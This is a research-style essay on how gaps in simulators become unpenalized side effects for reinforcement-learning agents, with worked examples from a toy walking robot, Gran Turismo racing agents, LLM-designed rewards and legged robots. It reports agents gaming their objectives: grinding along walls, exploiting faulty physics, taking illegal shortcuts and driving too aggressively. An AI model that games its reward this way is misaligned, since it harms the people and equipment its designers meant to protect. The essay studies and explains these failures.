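# What a simulator leaves out: unmodelled quantities as unpenalized side effects

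## How an omission becomes a free action

A simulator is a program that takes the state of a system and an action, and returns the next state. Engineers use simulators in place of real robots, vehicles and networks, mostly because experiments on real machines are slow and break things. Inside the simulator they run an optimizer, a procedure that searches for the behaviour with the highest score. In robotics the usual optimizer is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring larger rewards. This produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action from what the robot observes. Engineers then copy the policy onto real hardware, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

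Every simulator leaves things out. A rigid-body physics engine, for example, usually has no variable for the sound of a collision or the scratch it leaves on the floor. If an action causes such damage, the score doesn't change, so nothing steers the optimizer away from that action. Simulated race cars have learned to steer by grinding along walls. AI safety researchers use the term side effect for a change an agent causes that its task doesn't require and its objective doesn't mention. A gap in a simulator can produce side effects even when the optimizer works correctly.

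### State, action and reward

*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) describes a simple simulator of a Baxter robot that holds a tool between two fingers and has to swing it to a chosen angle. The state is five numbers: the tool's angular distance from the target, its rotation speed, the gripper's angle and speed, and the gap between the fingers. The action is two numbers, an acceleration for the arm and a direction in which to move the fingers. The transition rule, which determines the next state from the current state and action, is an equation of motion for a two-part arm with friction at the fingertips. The simulator does not model motor temperature, fingertip wear, or damage caused by a falling tool.

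The objective is the score that the optimizer maximizes, including all rewards and penalties. Here the reward at each step is minus the angular distance to the target, divided by a constant, plus a bonus of 1 when the tool is close to the target and at rest. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of the objective. Each pair of a state s and an action a contributes its reward R(s, a) multiplied by how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits counting somewhat less, and the objective is the sum of these contributions. A consequence that changes neither the rewards nor the visits does not change the sum.

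The optimizer receives even less information than the simulator computes. Antonova and Cruciani's learning algorithm has no direct access to the equation of motion. Gym, a library of standard exercises for reinforcement learning, includes a simulated four-legged "ant" whose reward depends on its position along one axis. The library leaves that position out of the ant's observations, so the algorithm has to infer it from the rewards. The optimizer learns what people want from a robot only through the reward. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning in the newsletter Interconnects, says that a metric outside the reward has "a weight of 0".

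### Absent, unscored and slow quantities

Consider a route planner in a car. It holds a map with distances and speeds, and it ranks routes by arrival time.

The noise under people's bedroom windows is an absent quantity because it matters but the planner has no variable for it. Fuel is an unscored quantity if the planner calculates how many litres each route uses but ranks the routes by time. Tyre tread is a slow quantity. It changes so little in one trip that a program learning from one trip at a time could not connect the route with the worn tyre, even if the planner tracked the tread and penalized its wear. A designer can fix the fuel problem by adding a term to the objective. The tread problem requires longer episodes (an episode is one training attempt, from start to reset) or a substitute measure that changes faster. The noise problem requires someone to add knowledge that the planner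 does not contain.

Designers often leave details out on purpose to save computing time. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies planners that run faster by ignoring some of an action's possible outcomes. It defines the resulting side effects as risky states that an action can lead to but that the reduced model omits. Planning with the full model would avoid them, but it would take the computing time that the reduction was meant to save. Other omissions are unintentional. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the choice of training environment, like the reward, as part of specifying a task, and note that false assumptions about the environment are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

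Some omissions are accidents, and a cost can be missing in practice even when the written objective includes it. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, and its documentation gives a reward formula for the ant that subtracts a contact cost. The documentation also warns that, with certain combinations of versions, users reported contact forces that were always 0. A cost computed from those forces would presumably have been 0 too, however hard the ant hit the ground. A later Farama Foundation release note, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, lists a fix for a contact cost that "was previously always 0".

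### The landing-speed example

Omitting a quantity from a simulator sets its penalty to zero, whereas modelling it with an error makes the penalty slightly wrong. The two affect optimization very differently, even though the difference between them is in a sense one of degree.

Suppose a walking robot can choose the speed u at which its foot lands, from 0 (the foot barely moves) to 1 (as fast as the motors allow). The figures are invented. Faster steps cover more ground, with diminishing returns, and the simulator scores progress as 10u − 4u². The slope, 10 − 8u, is still 2 at u = 1, so the score rises throughout the range and the optimizer picks u = 1, for a score of 6.

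On the real robot, each landing also wears the joints, which reduces the real value by 6u². The simulator has no term for this wear. At u = 1 the real value is 6 − 6 = 0, the same as standing still. The best real choice maximizes 10u − 4u² − 6u², or 10u − 10u², which peaks at u = 0.5. There, progress is 4 and wear is 1.5, so the real value is 2.5.

Now let the simulator subtract something for wear, with the wrong coefficient:

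| Wear term in the simulator | Speed chosen | Simulated score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 1u² | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 3u² (half the real wear) | 0.71 | 3.57 | 2.04 |
| 5u² | 0.56 | 2.78 | 2.47 |
| 6u² (correct) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 12u² (twice the real wear) | 0.31 | 1.56 | 2.15 |

Setting the penalty a sixth too low loses about one per cent of the attainable value. Setting it at half or double its correct value loses less than a fifth, and leaving it out loses all of it. A rough estimate is therefore far better than none, but a very small penalty may have no effect, because the optimizer stays at top speed until the coefficient passes 1.

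Errors can do more harm than in this example, which has one variable and a smooth curve. A physics engine can be wrong in many places, and an optimizer may find the error that raises its score. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The faulty physics gave the robot a benefit that does not exist in reality, whereas an omission hides a real drawback.

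If the optimizer starts at u = 0 and raises the speed gradually, the simulated score and the real value both rise until u = 0.5. After that, the score keeps rising while the real value falls. Between u = 0.9 and u = 1, the score gains 0.24 while wear rises by 1.14. Skalse and colleagues draw a curve of this shape for reward hacking, their term for cases in which optimizing an imperfect objective leads to poor results under the true objective.

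Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar at a much larger scale. Under their conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces something valuable. In the landing example, the right limit is to stop the search at 0.5, but nobody would know that without measuring the wear. Marklund and colleagues also grant that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective, which is a fair description of the worn joints.

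### Incentive and indifference

Wear goes up in this example because hard landings help the robot make progress. Since wear is unmodelled, this creates an incentive, and the optimizer increases wear as long as doing so raises the score. Suppose the robot also has a loose panel that rattles or stays quiet depending on how the robot holds an unused arm, and that the arm has no effect on progress. This is a case of indifference, because the rattle doesn't affect the score. How much the panel rattles depends on accidents, such as the random numbers in the network at the start of training.

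An agent that is indifferent to a side effect can still do harm, but it is much easier to correct than one that gains from the side effect. If the simulator has a variable on which to base a penalty, any positive penalty will make the indifferent agent prefer to avoid the side effect, whereas an agent that gains from it needs a penalty larger than the gain.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known short statement of the problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The qualifier "often" matters because variables go to extremes where there is an incentive to push them there, as with u = 1. There is no such incentive for the rattling panel, so it could end up anywhere.

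*dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, discusses whether a modest target would remove the pull towards extremes. Suppose the objective is to keep some output v at 15, and the score is −(v − 15)². The expected score is then −(E(v) − 15)² minus the variance of v. Getting the average right makes the first term zero, but the optimizer can still gain by forcing the variance towards zero. In an unpredictable world, that may require unusual control over many other things. Similarly, a robot that has to hold a fixed walking speed gains nothing by going faster, but it may still stamp if stamping keeps the speed steady and isn't penalized.

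Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn Russell's remark into theorems. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. A constraint ties the attributes together, so that more of one leaves less room for the others. If the robot's optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it slightly to raise an attribute in its objective. The outcome can become arbitrarily bad if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute has room to fall a long way.

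That proof depends on the budget, which gives every unmentioned attribute some worth to the robot as raw material, so the robot is never simply indifferent to one at the optimum. This isn't true of every quantity a simulator leaves out, so the theorem doesn't predict that every missing quantity will go to its worst value. For their remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only where doing so yields more of a mentioned one. Without this assumption, the worst case is a robot that destroys a great deal for almost no gain, and the only safe course for its owner is to switch it off at once.

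### When an omission does no harm

A missing cost may be harmless because it moves with something the objective already contains. A delivery firm that scores drivers only by time loses little by leaving out the fuel they burn while queueing, because less time in the queue also saves fuel. An omitted cost matters only if adding it would change the ranking of behaviours. Even a cost that rises with the score is harmless if it rises by less than one unit for each unit of score. Wear in the landing example meets this condition below u = 0.5 but not above it, so nobody would have noticed the omission if the motors had been half as fast.

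Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot and three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. An objective that omits only the kitchen never ranks one plan above another when the true ranking is the reverse, so they call it unhackable. An objective that also omits the bedroom ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together, which is the reverse of the true ranking. Even the unhackable objective gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, which may well stay dirty.

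Past data can make an omission look safer than it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues under which an objective can correlate with the true one across ordinary behaviour and still be hackable, if the behaviour that maximizes it does worse by the true measure than ordinary behaviour. Engineers who had only watched landings below 0.5 would have seen score and real value rise together every time.

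### What a penalty inside the simulator cannot distinguish

An objective computed in a simulator gives the same value to real runs that differ only in what the simulator leaves out. Let a real history h be everything that happens in a real run, including heat, noise and neighbours, and let the simulated history m(h) be the same run with only the simulator's variables. Many real histories share one simulated history. Any reward, constraint or penalty that engineers compute in the simulator is a function f of m(h), so if m(h₁) = m(h₂), then f(m(h₁)) = f(m(h₂)). Multiplying f by a thousand does not help, because it scales both values equally.

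Two robots could walk the same path with the same joint angles and forces, one across an empty warehouse and the other above a sleeping child. If the simulator doesn't model the room below, no term in the objective can favour the warehouse. General side-effect penalties, which are meant to discourage change without a list of bad changes, have the same limit when computed from simulated states.

An omitted quantity can still be penalized if it is recoverable, meaning predictable from variables that the simulator does have. The landing simulator omits wear but includes u, and wear is 6u², so any two real histories with the same u have the same wear. Someone can measure wear on real hardware, fit the formula and subtract 6u² from the score. The formula comes from outside the simulator, so the simulator needs no model of metal fatigue to use it.

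Adjusting the penalty weights often recovers only part of the lost value. Suppose that wear is 3u² on carpet and 9u² on concrete, that the robot spends half its time on each, and that the simulator does not distinguish floors. The best available penalty is the average, 6u², which leads the robot to choose u = 0.5 on both floors, for a mean value of 2.5. With a floor variable and a sensor to detect the floor type, it could choose 0.71 on carpet and 0.38 on concrete, for a mean of about 2.75. No choice of weights can recover this difference without the added variable.

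Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) suggest in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that an agent learning from outside feedback may only need to observe the conditions that trigger a side effect. In one of their examples, an autonomous car saves time by driving fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians. A driving simulator that included the puddles and pedestrians could penalize the splash without simulating the water. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* recommends adding detail to the states that lead to risky ones rather than to the risky states themselves. This seems right, because a warning is most useful while the robot can still choose another action.

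### Why randomized parameters do not supply the missing cost

Roboticists' standard way to handle mismatches between a simulator and reality is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, so that the policy has to work across a range of possible worlds. This is often called domain randomization. Antonova and Cruciani added 10 per cent noise to their friction values and random delays of up to 10 per cent to the movements of the arm and fingers. In 30 trials with each tool on the real Baxter robot, the policy succeeded about 93 per cent of the time with the tool they had modelled and about 83 per cent with a second tool made of a different material. A simulator is faithful to the real system only in particular respects. Policies from V-REP, a more elaborate simulator, failed completely because V-REP oversimplified how the robot carries out its commands.

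All of that concerns errors, and adding noise to friction only varies a quantity the simulator already has. The optimizer maximizes the average score over the random draws, and if none of the scores includes wear, neither does their average. In the landing example, if the 10 and the 4 each vary by up to 10 per cent, the draw least favourable to hard landings is 9u − 4.4u². Its slope at u = 1 is still positive, at 0.2, so the optimizer lands at full speed in every draw.

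Randomization can reduce joint wear by luck, even when the simulator doesn't model it. If the floor in some draws is so slippery that hard landings end in a fall, the policy will learn to land more gently, which also protects the joints. The penalty for falling then substitutes for the missing wear penalty, but only while the landings that wear the joints also cause falls. If an engineer gives the robot better grip, hard landings no longer cause falls and the joints lose this protection.

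## Racing agents that steer by hitting walls

Gran Turismo is a series of PlayStation racing games with physics realistic enough that the games have helped recruit race drivers. In 2020 a group from Sony and the University of Zurich trained a neural network to drive alone in one of them, Gran Turismo Sport. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) report that the network beat the best lap of each of more than 50,000 human players. They also report that versions trained without a penalty for touching walls did not brake for sharp curves, but ground along the wall until the track straightened.

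### The progress reward

Fuchs and colleagues wanted the shortest possible lap time, but lap time makes a poor reward. It arrives only once a lap, after hundreds of steering commands, so it is hard to determine which of them helped. They therefore projected the car's position onto the centre line of the track at each step and rewarded the network for the distance gained since the previous step.

They trained on four PlayStation 4 consoles, each running 20 cars at once, and could not run the game faster than real time. The network received the car's velocity and acceleration, its distance from the track edges in 13 directions, the curvature of the road ahead and a flag for wall contact. It controlled the steering and a combined throttle and brake. After 56 to 73 hours of training, or about 950,000 km of driving on average, it was faster than the fastest human.

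In the first of three settings, the network's best lap took 1:15.913. The best of 52,303 human players took 1:16.062, the median player 1:22.300, and the game's built-in driver 1:26.899. In the other two settings, the network beat the best human by 0.04 and 0.62 seconds.

All of these laps come from agents trained with a wall penalty. Without the penalty, the reward did not depend on wall contact, although the game computed it and the network received it as an input. The agents also had an incentive to touch the wall, because braking loses progress and a wall turns the car without braking. The group therefore subtracted c‖v‖² from the reward at every step in which the car touched a wall, where v is the car's velocity and c is a constant set to 0.0005.

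### Why a fixed penalty failed

Fuchs and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty for wall contact. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored the penalty or braked fully and stood still to avoid hitting a wall. They then based the penalty on the square of the car's speed, reasoning that a car that hits a wall loses acceleration according to its kinetic energy. They don't explain why no fixed penalty worked, but a rough calculation suggests a reason.

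During training, the network issued ten commands a second. The paper gives no units, so we assume that the reward counts metres and that speed is in metres per second. The table compares the squared penalty with a fixed penalty of 1.25, which equals the squared penalty at 50 metres per second (180 km/h).

| Speed along the wall (m/s) | Progress per step | Reward with squared penalty | Reward with fixed penalty |
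|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.75 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The fixed penalty is largest relative to the reward for distance when the car is slow. A network at the start of training can barely steer and constantly hits walls, so at 5 metres per second it would score better by parking. Raising the penalty enough to deter a car at 50 metres per second makes parking even more favourable, while lowering it lets a fast car scrape the walls with too little penalty to deter it. The squared penalty is almost zero at low speed, so an untrained network can hit walls often and still earn some reward for the distance it covers.

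On these assumptions, scraping along a wall at 180 km/h still earns a net reward of 3.75 per step, and the net reward is positive at any speed below 200 metres per second. To deter scraping, the penalty only had to make it less rewarding than taking the corner properly, which requires a much smaller penalty than making the net reward negative.

### Did the walls save time?

Fuchs and colleagues blame the grinding on discounting, which counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. Their discount factor for the faster car was 0.982 per step, so a reward 3.8 seconds away counted for half and a reward ten seconds away for about a sixth. Braking loses progress at first and regains it on the way out of the curve. If braking loses a car 10 metres at once and gains it 20 metres five seconds later (the figures are invented), the discounted gain is about 8 metres, so training favours hitting the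 wall even though the lap is slower. On this account, the grinding was a mistake by the group's own standard, and the penalty corrected it.

Other researchers at Sony give a different reason. Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same penalty, with a car and track from one of the original settings, and write that it stops the policy from learning "a more efficient time-saving strategy by hitting a wall". Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, say their wall penalty prevents the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. If they are right, the optimizer had found a real way to save time, and the problem with it was something lap time doesn't measure.

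The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Giving later rewards more weight should correct a mistake caused by discounting, without anyone having to think of walls. It wouldn't remove a real shortcut, which someone would have to notice and penalize.

The direct test would be to train agents without the wall penalty at several discount factors and time their laps. Fuchs and colleagues don't give lap times for the grinding policies, and Vasco and colleagues don't report training without the penalty. What evidence there is points both ways:

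- When Fuchs and colleagues delayed the trained network's reactions by 100 milliseconds, it braked too late for the sharpest curve, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. A top player they invited said that touching the wall ruins his whole lap. But a botched corner is not the same thing as a practised scrape.
- Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, removed a related penalty, the one for leaving the track. Laps became slower, at 115.07 seconds against 114.47, and more of them went out of bounds. So a penalty can help an optimizer find the fast legal lap that its designers wanted all along.
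- Vasco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9896, which roughly doubles the time over which rewards count, and kept a wall penalty anyway. They may have kept it out of habit.

Both accounts are probably right for some corners. Where scraping the wall is the quickest way round, heavy discounting isn't needed to explain why the agent does it. Heavy discounting could explain why the agent also hits the wall at corners where scraping is slower.

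### Whether the cars could be damaged

Fuchs and colleagues don't say whether hitting a wall damaged the simulated car, and Vasco and colleagues don't mention damage. Fuchs and colleagues had no insight into the game's car dynamics and worked through an interface that reported each car's state and accepted commands. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a referee for the 2022 paper notes that Gran Turismo allows tyre wear but that the manuscript didn't seem to say whether it was on. The referee adds that tyre wear, brake temperature, engine output and other conditions change constantly in a real race, while the simulated conditions can stay constant.

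If damage was turned off in the simulator, scraping the walls could not have lowered the agent's reward by worsening the car's condition. If it was on, a damaged car would presumably have been slower and made less progress, but the training runs lasted only 100 seconds, so that loss would have had little time to build up. Either way, the reward would not have accounted for repair costs or injuries to a driver.

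The wall penalty incidentally reduces side effects that the simulator leaves out, but it is a crude proxy for them. The formula uses the car's total speed rather than its speed toward the wall, so at the moment of contact, a car that brushes the barrier at 180 km/h gets the same penalty as one that hits it head-on at the same speed. This hardly matters for lap times in a game, but anyone who reused the penalty to protect a real car would want to change it.

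Wurman, who led the later project at Sony AI, gave Digital Trends a milder example of the gap between the game and a real car. The agent used the full width of the track very well and sometimes put two tyres in the grass. The game's rules allow this, but he said a driver couldn't quite do it in a real race car. Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, wanted a model of good racing style, so the team changed the agent to stay between the lines more.

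### Other cars

That later agent, GT Sophy, had to race against opponents. Wurman and colleagues kept the progress reward and added penalties for hitting a wall, leaving the track and losing traction. The progress reward alone did not teach the agent to win, because the agent could collect large rewards by following a fast opponent without risking a pass. The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground.

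Rivals give an agent a stronger incentive to do harm than the walls did. Hitting a wall slows the agent down, but nudging a rival into a spin gains it ground, for which it earns the passing reward. Wurman and colleagues note that even a small bump at the wrong moment can make an opponent lose control.

The game recorded when two cars touched but not who was to blame, and human stewards judge blame partly by context. The team tried several formulas for assigning fault, but as it tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalized every collision regardless of fault and added a further penalty for those that were probably unacceptable. When the team removed parts of these penalties in later tests, the agent became more aggressive again. On the Gran Turismo website, Wurman says the team underestimated how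 hard it would be to avoid both an "overly aggressive" agent and an "overly timid" one.

The choice of opponents in the simulator can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the terms in the reward. GT Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. Training against copies of itself also worked poorly, because a human may brake slightly earlier for a difficult corner, and an agent that doesn't expect this will run into the back of the car ahead.

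Two later agents drove from camera images instead of exact track data. The first, by Vasco and colleagues, raced alone in Gran Turismo 7 and beat the best of more than 130,000 players in each of three settings. Its wall penalty, no longer squared, is the time spent touching the wall during a step multiplied by the car's speed, which gives the length of wall scraped. The weight is 10, so if the reward is in metres and seconds, each metre of scraping cancels the reward for ten metres of progress. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, doubled the weight to 20 for an agent that races against 19 other cars.

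On the same assumption about units, the original penalty cancelled the reward for only a quarter of a metre of progress for each metre scraped at 180 km/h. The newer penalties are tens of times heavier and make scraping worse than standing still at any speed. The agents still learned to race, so a wall penalty can exceed the progress reward without teaching the agent to stand still. The learning algorithm, the discount factor and other things had changed along with the formula, and none of the papers isolates the reason. The newer penalty, like the squared one, shrinks towards zero as the car slows down, which plausibly contributed.

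To discourage contact with other cars, Lee and colleagues combined a fixed penalty for any touch with a penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed. From each training run, they then picked the version with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion did in their worst race. On the Sarthe circuit, the agent still spent more time in contact overall than the champion. Lee and colleagues attributed this to randomness at the crowded first corner, although GT Sophy had less contact there.

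### A language model writes the reward

By then Sony's researchers had spent years adding terms to the reward by hand. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked whether a language model could design the reward from a one-line description: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this sentence and a commented list of the variables describing the cars and track. In each round it wrote ten reward functions in code. In the first round the team had no basis for preferring any of these, but in later rounds they used earlier comparisons to discard half, then trained an agent on each of the remaining five. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents in pairs from video and driving data and picked the best. A researcher watched this agent and wrote comments, which the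 team added to the prompt for the next round. After four rounds the team trained a final agent for about as long as GT Sophy was trained.

The test was a four-lap race from last place against 19 built-in drivers. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars, or more time off the track, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The team repeated the whole process ten times for each method:

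| Method | Final agents within the limits | Final agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system with a model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The third row shows the problem of omissions most clearly. When a model's comments replaced a person's, the system could still produce a fast agent, but seven of the ten broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track, so a person was still needed to watch the car and object. The team added time spent off the track to the test only after seeing some agents take illegal shortcuts.

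Ma and colleagues sorted the terms in 200 of the generated reward functions. All 200 rewarded progress and penalized both collisions and leaving the track. About 91 per cent penalized jerky driving, 59 per cent rewarded clean overtaking, and 3.5 per cent penalized overtaking off the track. (Elsewhere in the paper the team says that smoothness penalties appeared only "occasionally", which is hard to square with 91 per cent.)

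Collisions and track limits hardly count as the model's unprompted additions, since the task called for rule-abiding, sporting driving and the prompt defined what it meant to be out of bounds. Smoothness is a better candidate because the task didn't mention it, although a person's comments in an earlier round may have. The list has no separate category for walls, whereas GT Sophy's hand-written reward has a separate wall penalty. Some of the generated collision terms may cover walls, but the published counts don't show how many. The final test didn't measure wall contact either, so an agent could have scraped along the walls while staying within the track limits.

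None of the ten most common categories concerns damage, tyre wear or fuel. This may be because they matter little in a four-lap race, or because the list of variables given to the model included nothing it could use to measure them. A language model can supply a good deal of ordinary knowledge about what people dislike, but its reward functions can only use variables the game provides.

The generated functions differed mostly in how much weight they gave each term. By adjusting the weights, Ma and colleagues could make nearly all of them agree almost perfectly with the most successful one on recorded driving. They retrained two weak agents with adjusted weights. One improved, while the other placed better in races but collided more than the near-perfect agreement would suggest. Again, agreement on past driving did not reliably predict how an agent would behave when trained on the reward.

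### Ross Chastain at Martinsville

The best-known wall ride was by a human driver in a real car. On 30 October 2022 Ross Chastain began the last lap of a NASCAR stock-car race at Martinsville Speedway in Virginia in tenth place. He needed to gain two places to reach the four-driver final that decides the championship. On the back straight he shifted up to fifth gear, kept his foot on the accelerator and let the outside wall guide the car through the last two turns. He passed five cars, finished fifth and took the place in the final that would have gone to Denny Hamlin. Officials later moved him up to fourth after disqualifying another driver.

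Chastain told reporters afterwards that he got the idea from *NASCAR 2005*, a video game he played on a Nintendo GameCube with his brother as a child. Players could get away with the move in the game, but he hadn't known whether it would work in a real car.

So a wall can save time on a real track, which lends some support to Imamura and colleagues' account of why agents use them. But Chastain did it in the last corner of the last lap. The wall damaged the side of his car, and on any earlier lap he would have had to keep racing in that condition. Here the finish was a few hundred metres away, so whatever happened to the car afterwards could not change his result. A heavily discounted reward has a similar effect at every corner, since it gives little weight to whatever the car loses later in the lap.

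NASCAR let the result stand. In January 2023, its officials announced that they would not write a new rule against the move because an existing safety rule covered it. Anyone who tried it again would receive a time penalty.

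## Broken gears, energy use and overheated motors in legged robots

Unlike Ross Chastain's car, which only had to last a few hundred metres after it hit the wall, a walking robot needs the same legs for its next run, and someone has to repair them when they break. Roboticists who train walking policies in simulation have therefore had to add penalties for damage, energy use and heat, because a task such as "walk at one metre per second" doesn't include them.

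### Knee gears in robot soccer

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught small humanoid robots at Google DeepMind to play one-against-one soccer. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motors. The group trained the policy in MuJoCo, a rigid-body physics engine, and copied it onto real robots without further training. The policy earned a reward of 1,000 for a goal and small rewards for actions such as walking forward and approaching the ball.

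Energetic running and kicking broke knee gears on the real robots because the foot hit the ground or the ball too hard. MuJoCo computes the forces that such an impact puts on a joint, but the reward didn't score them. The simulation didn't model gears breaking at all, so the simulated robot could keep playing after an impact of any size.

The group added a proxy penalty on knee torque, the twisting force at the joint. The penalty adds up the torque peaks above 5 newton metres (Nm) over time. The simulated motors could exert at most 4.1 Nm, so presumably only impacts crossed the threshold.

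This penalty was tiny compared with the reward for scoring. Its weight was 0.01, so if torque is in newton metres, 10 Nm of penalized torque subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each control step. A kick that raised the chance of a goal by more than about one in ten thousand would make up for a loss of 0.1. The penalty could therefore only soften kicks and footfalls whose force hardly affected the score. The final policies still "rarely broke knee gears", which suggests that much of the force had not helped the robot.

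A second new term dealt with an error in the simulator. The simulated robots leaned forward to walk faster, but real robots that did this often lost their balance and fell. The group added a small reward for an upright posture, which stayed at its full value up to a tilt of 11.5 degrees and then fell to zero at about 23 degrees.

With both terms in the reward, the learned policy still moved much faster than the scripted movements available for the OP3, although the group had tuned the scripted walk and turn for speed:

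| Movement on the real robot | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Getting up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | not possible | 2.77 m/s |

The scripted walk is cautious and keeps the robot's weight over its feet, so the table doesn't show how much the knee penalty slowed the learned policy. Measuring that would require running a policy without the penalty on real robots. The group reports no such comparison, nor any count of broken gears. The learned policy was also less steady, falling in 3 of 13 turning trials, while the scripted controller fell in none of its 10.

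The group also used domain randomization and gave the simulated robots random pushes. Policies trained without these measures fell every step or two on the real robots. Neither measure directly protected the knees, because the simulation didn't model gears breaking.

The knee penalty did not cover wear in other parts of the robots. Their performance declined quickly, mainly because the hip joints worked loose or the joint sensors lost their calibration, and the group had to service them regularly. Instead of changing the reward, the group limited some of the damage by laying rubber tiles on the pitch, fitting bumpers to the torso and modifying the hips to spread sideways loads. Unlike a penalty, which makes falls rarer, these changes reduce the damage each fall does.

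### What an energy penalty changes in a gait

A robot can walk without breaking anything and still waste most of its battery. The mechanical power of a motor is its torque multiplied by the speed at which the joint turns, and a physics engine computes both. Engineers usually penalize either the power or the square of the torque, summed over all the joints. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of four-legged robots on ground that moves up and down, uses a typical penalty of 0.0002 times the sum of the squared torques. For a robot with twelve joints exerting 10 Nm each, that comes to 0.24 per step, about a quarter of the penalty for one collision between the robot's own limbs. The same reward separately penalizes tilting, jerky commands and the wrong body height, among other things.

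Earlier work had shown that an energy term could replace much of such a list. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, with a three-part reward. The first part penalized departures from a target speed and a straight line, the second subtracted 0.04 times the total mechanical power of the twelve motors, and the third was a bonus for not falling over.

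They trained one policy for each of three target speeds, without specifying a footstep pattern. At 0.375 m/s the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs in step, and at 1.5 m/s it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same patterns appeared on the real robot. In simulation, the walking policy used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller with a hand-set walking pattern (30.7 units against 87.0). At the highest speed, the two used almost the same amount.

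Policies trained without the energy term tapped their feet on the ground at high frequency. The reward did not penalize the tapping itself, although one of these policies fell off the simulated terrain after 4 seconds. Fu and colleagues warn that such rapid joint movements can burn out real motors. A small energy term was enough to remove the tapping. If the published energy figures are in joules, the penalty at a trot was about 1.6 per step, the same as for missing the target speed by 0.08 m/s. Other common penalties, such as those on torque, foot slip and joint speed, would also have shrunk during training, although the reward didn't include them.

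An energy penalty alone is not always enough. Fu and colleagues found that policies trained on perfectly flat ground developed tilted, unstable gaits in all ten attempts, even with the penalty. A step that uses little energy can also land hard. For rough ground, which can quickly damage the hardware, they suggest additional penalties on such things as the force of footfalls.

The most energy-efficient gait changes with speed on other robots too. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four fixed gaits by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance covered. At 0.5 m/s, the cost of transport was 1.09 for trotting and 1.49 for pronking, in which the robot jumps off all four feet at once. At 2 m/s, pronking was more efficient, at 1.08 against 1.16 for trotting. A designer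 who prescribes one gait for every speed therefore wastes energy at some speeds.

A more recent experiment separates the effect of an energy penalty from that of limits on the motors. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained a Unitree Go2, a newer four-legged robot, to follow speed commands over stairs, slopes and rough ground. They penalized mechanical power, and they also set limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of the joints, on how fast the commands could change and on how far the body could tilt. When the simulated robot exceeded a limit, the training program reduced its reward for that step and the weight of all the rewards that followed, as though the episode might have ended there. The group then removed one component at a time:

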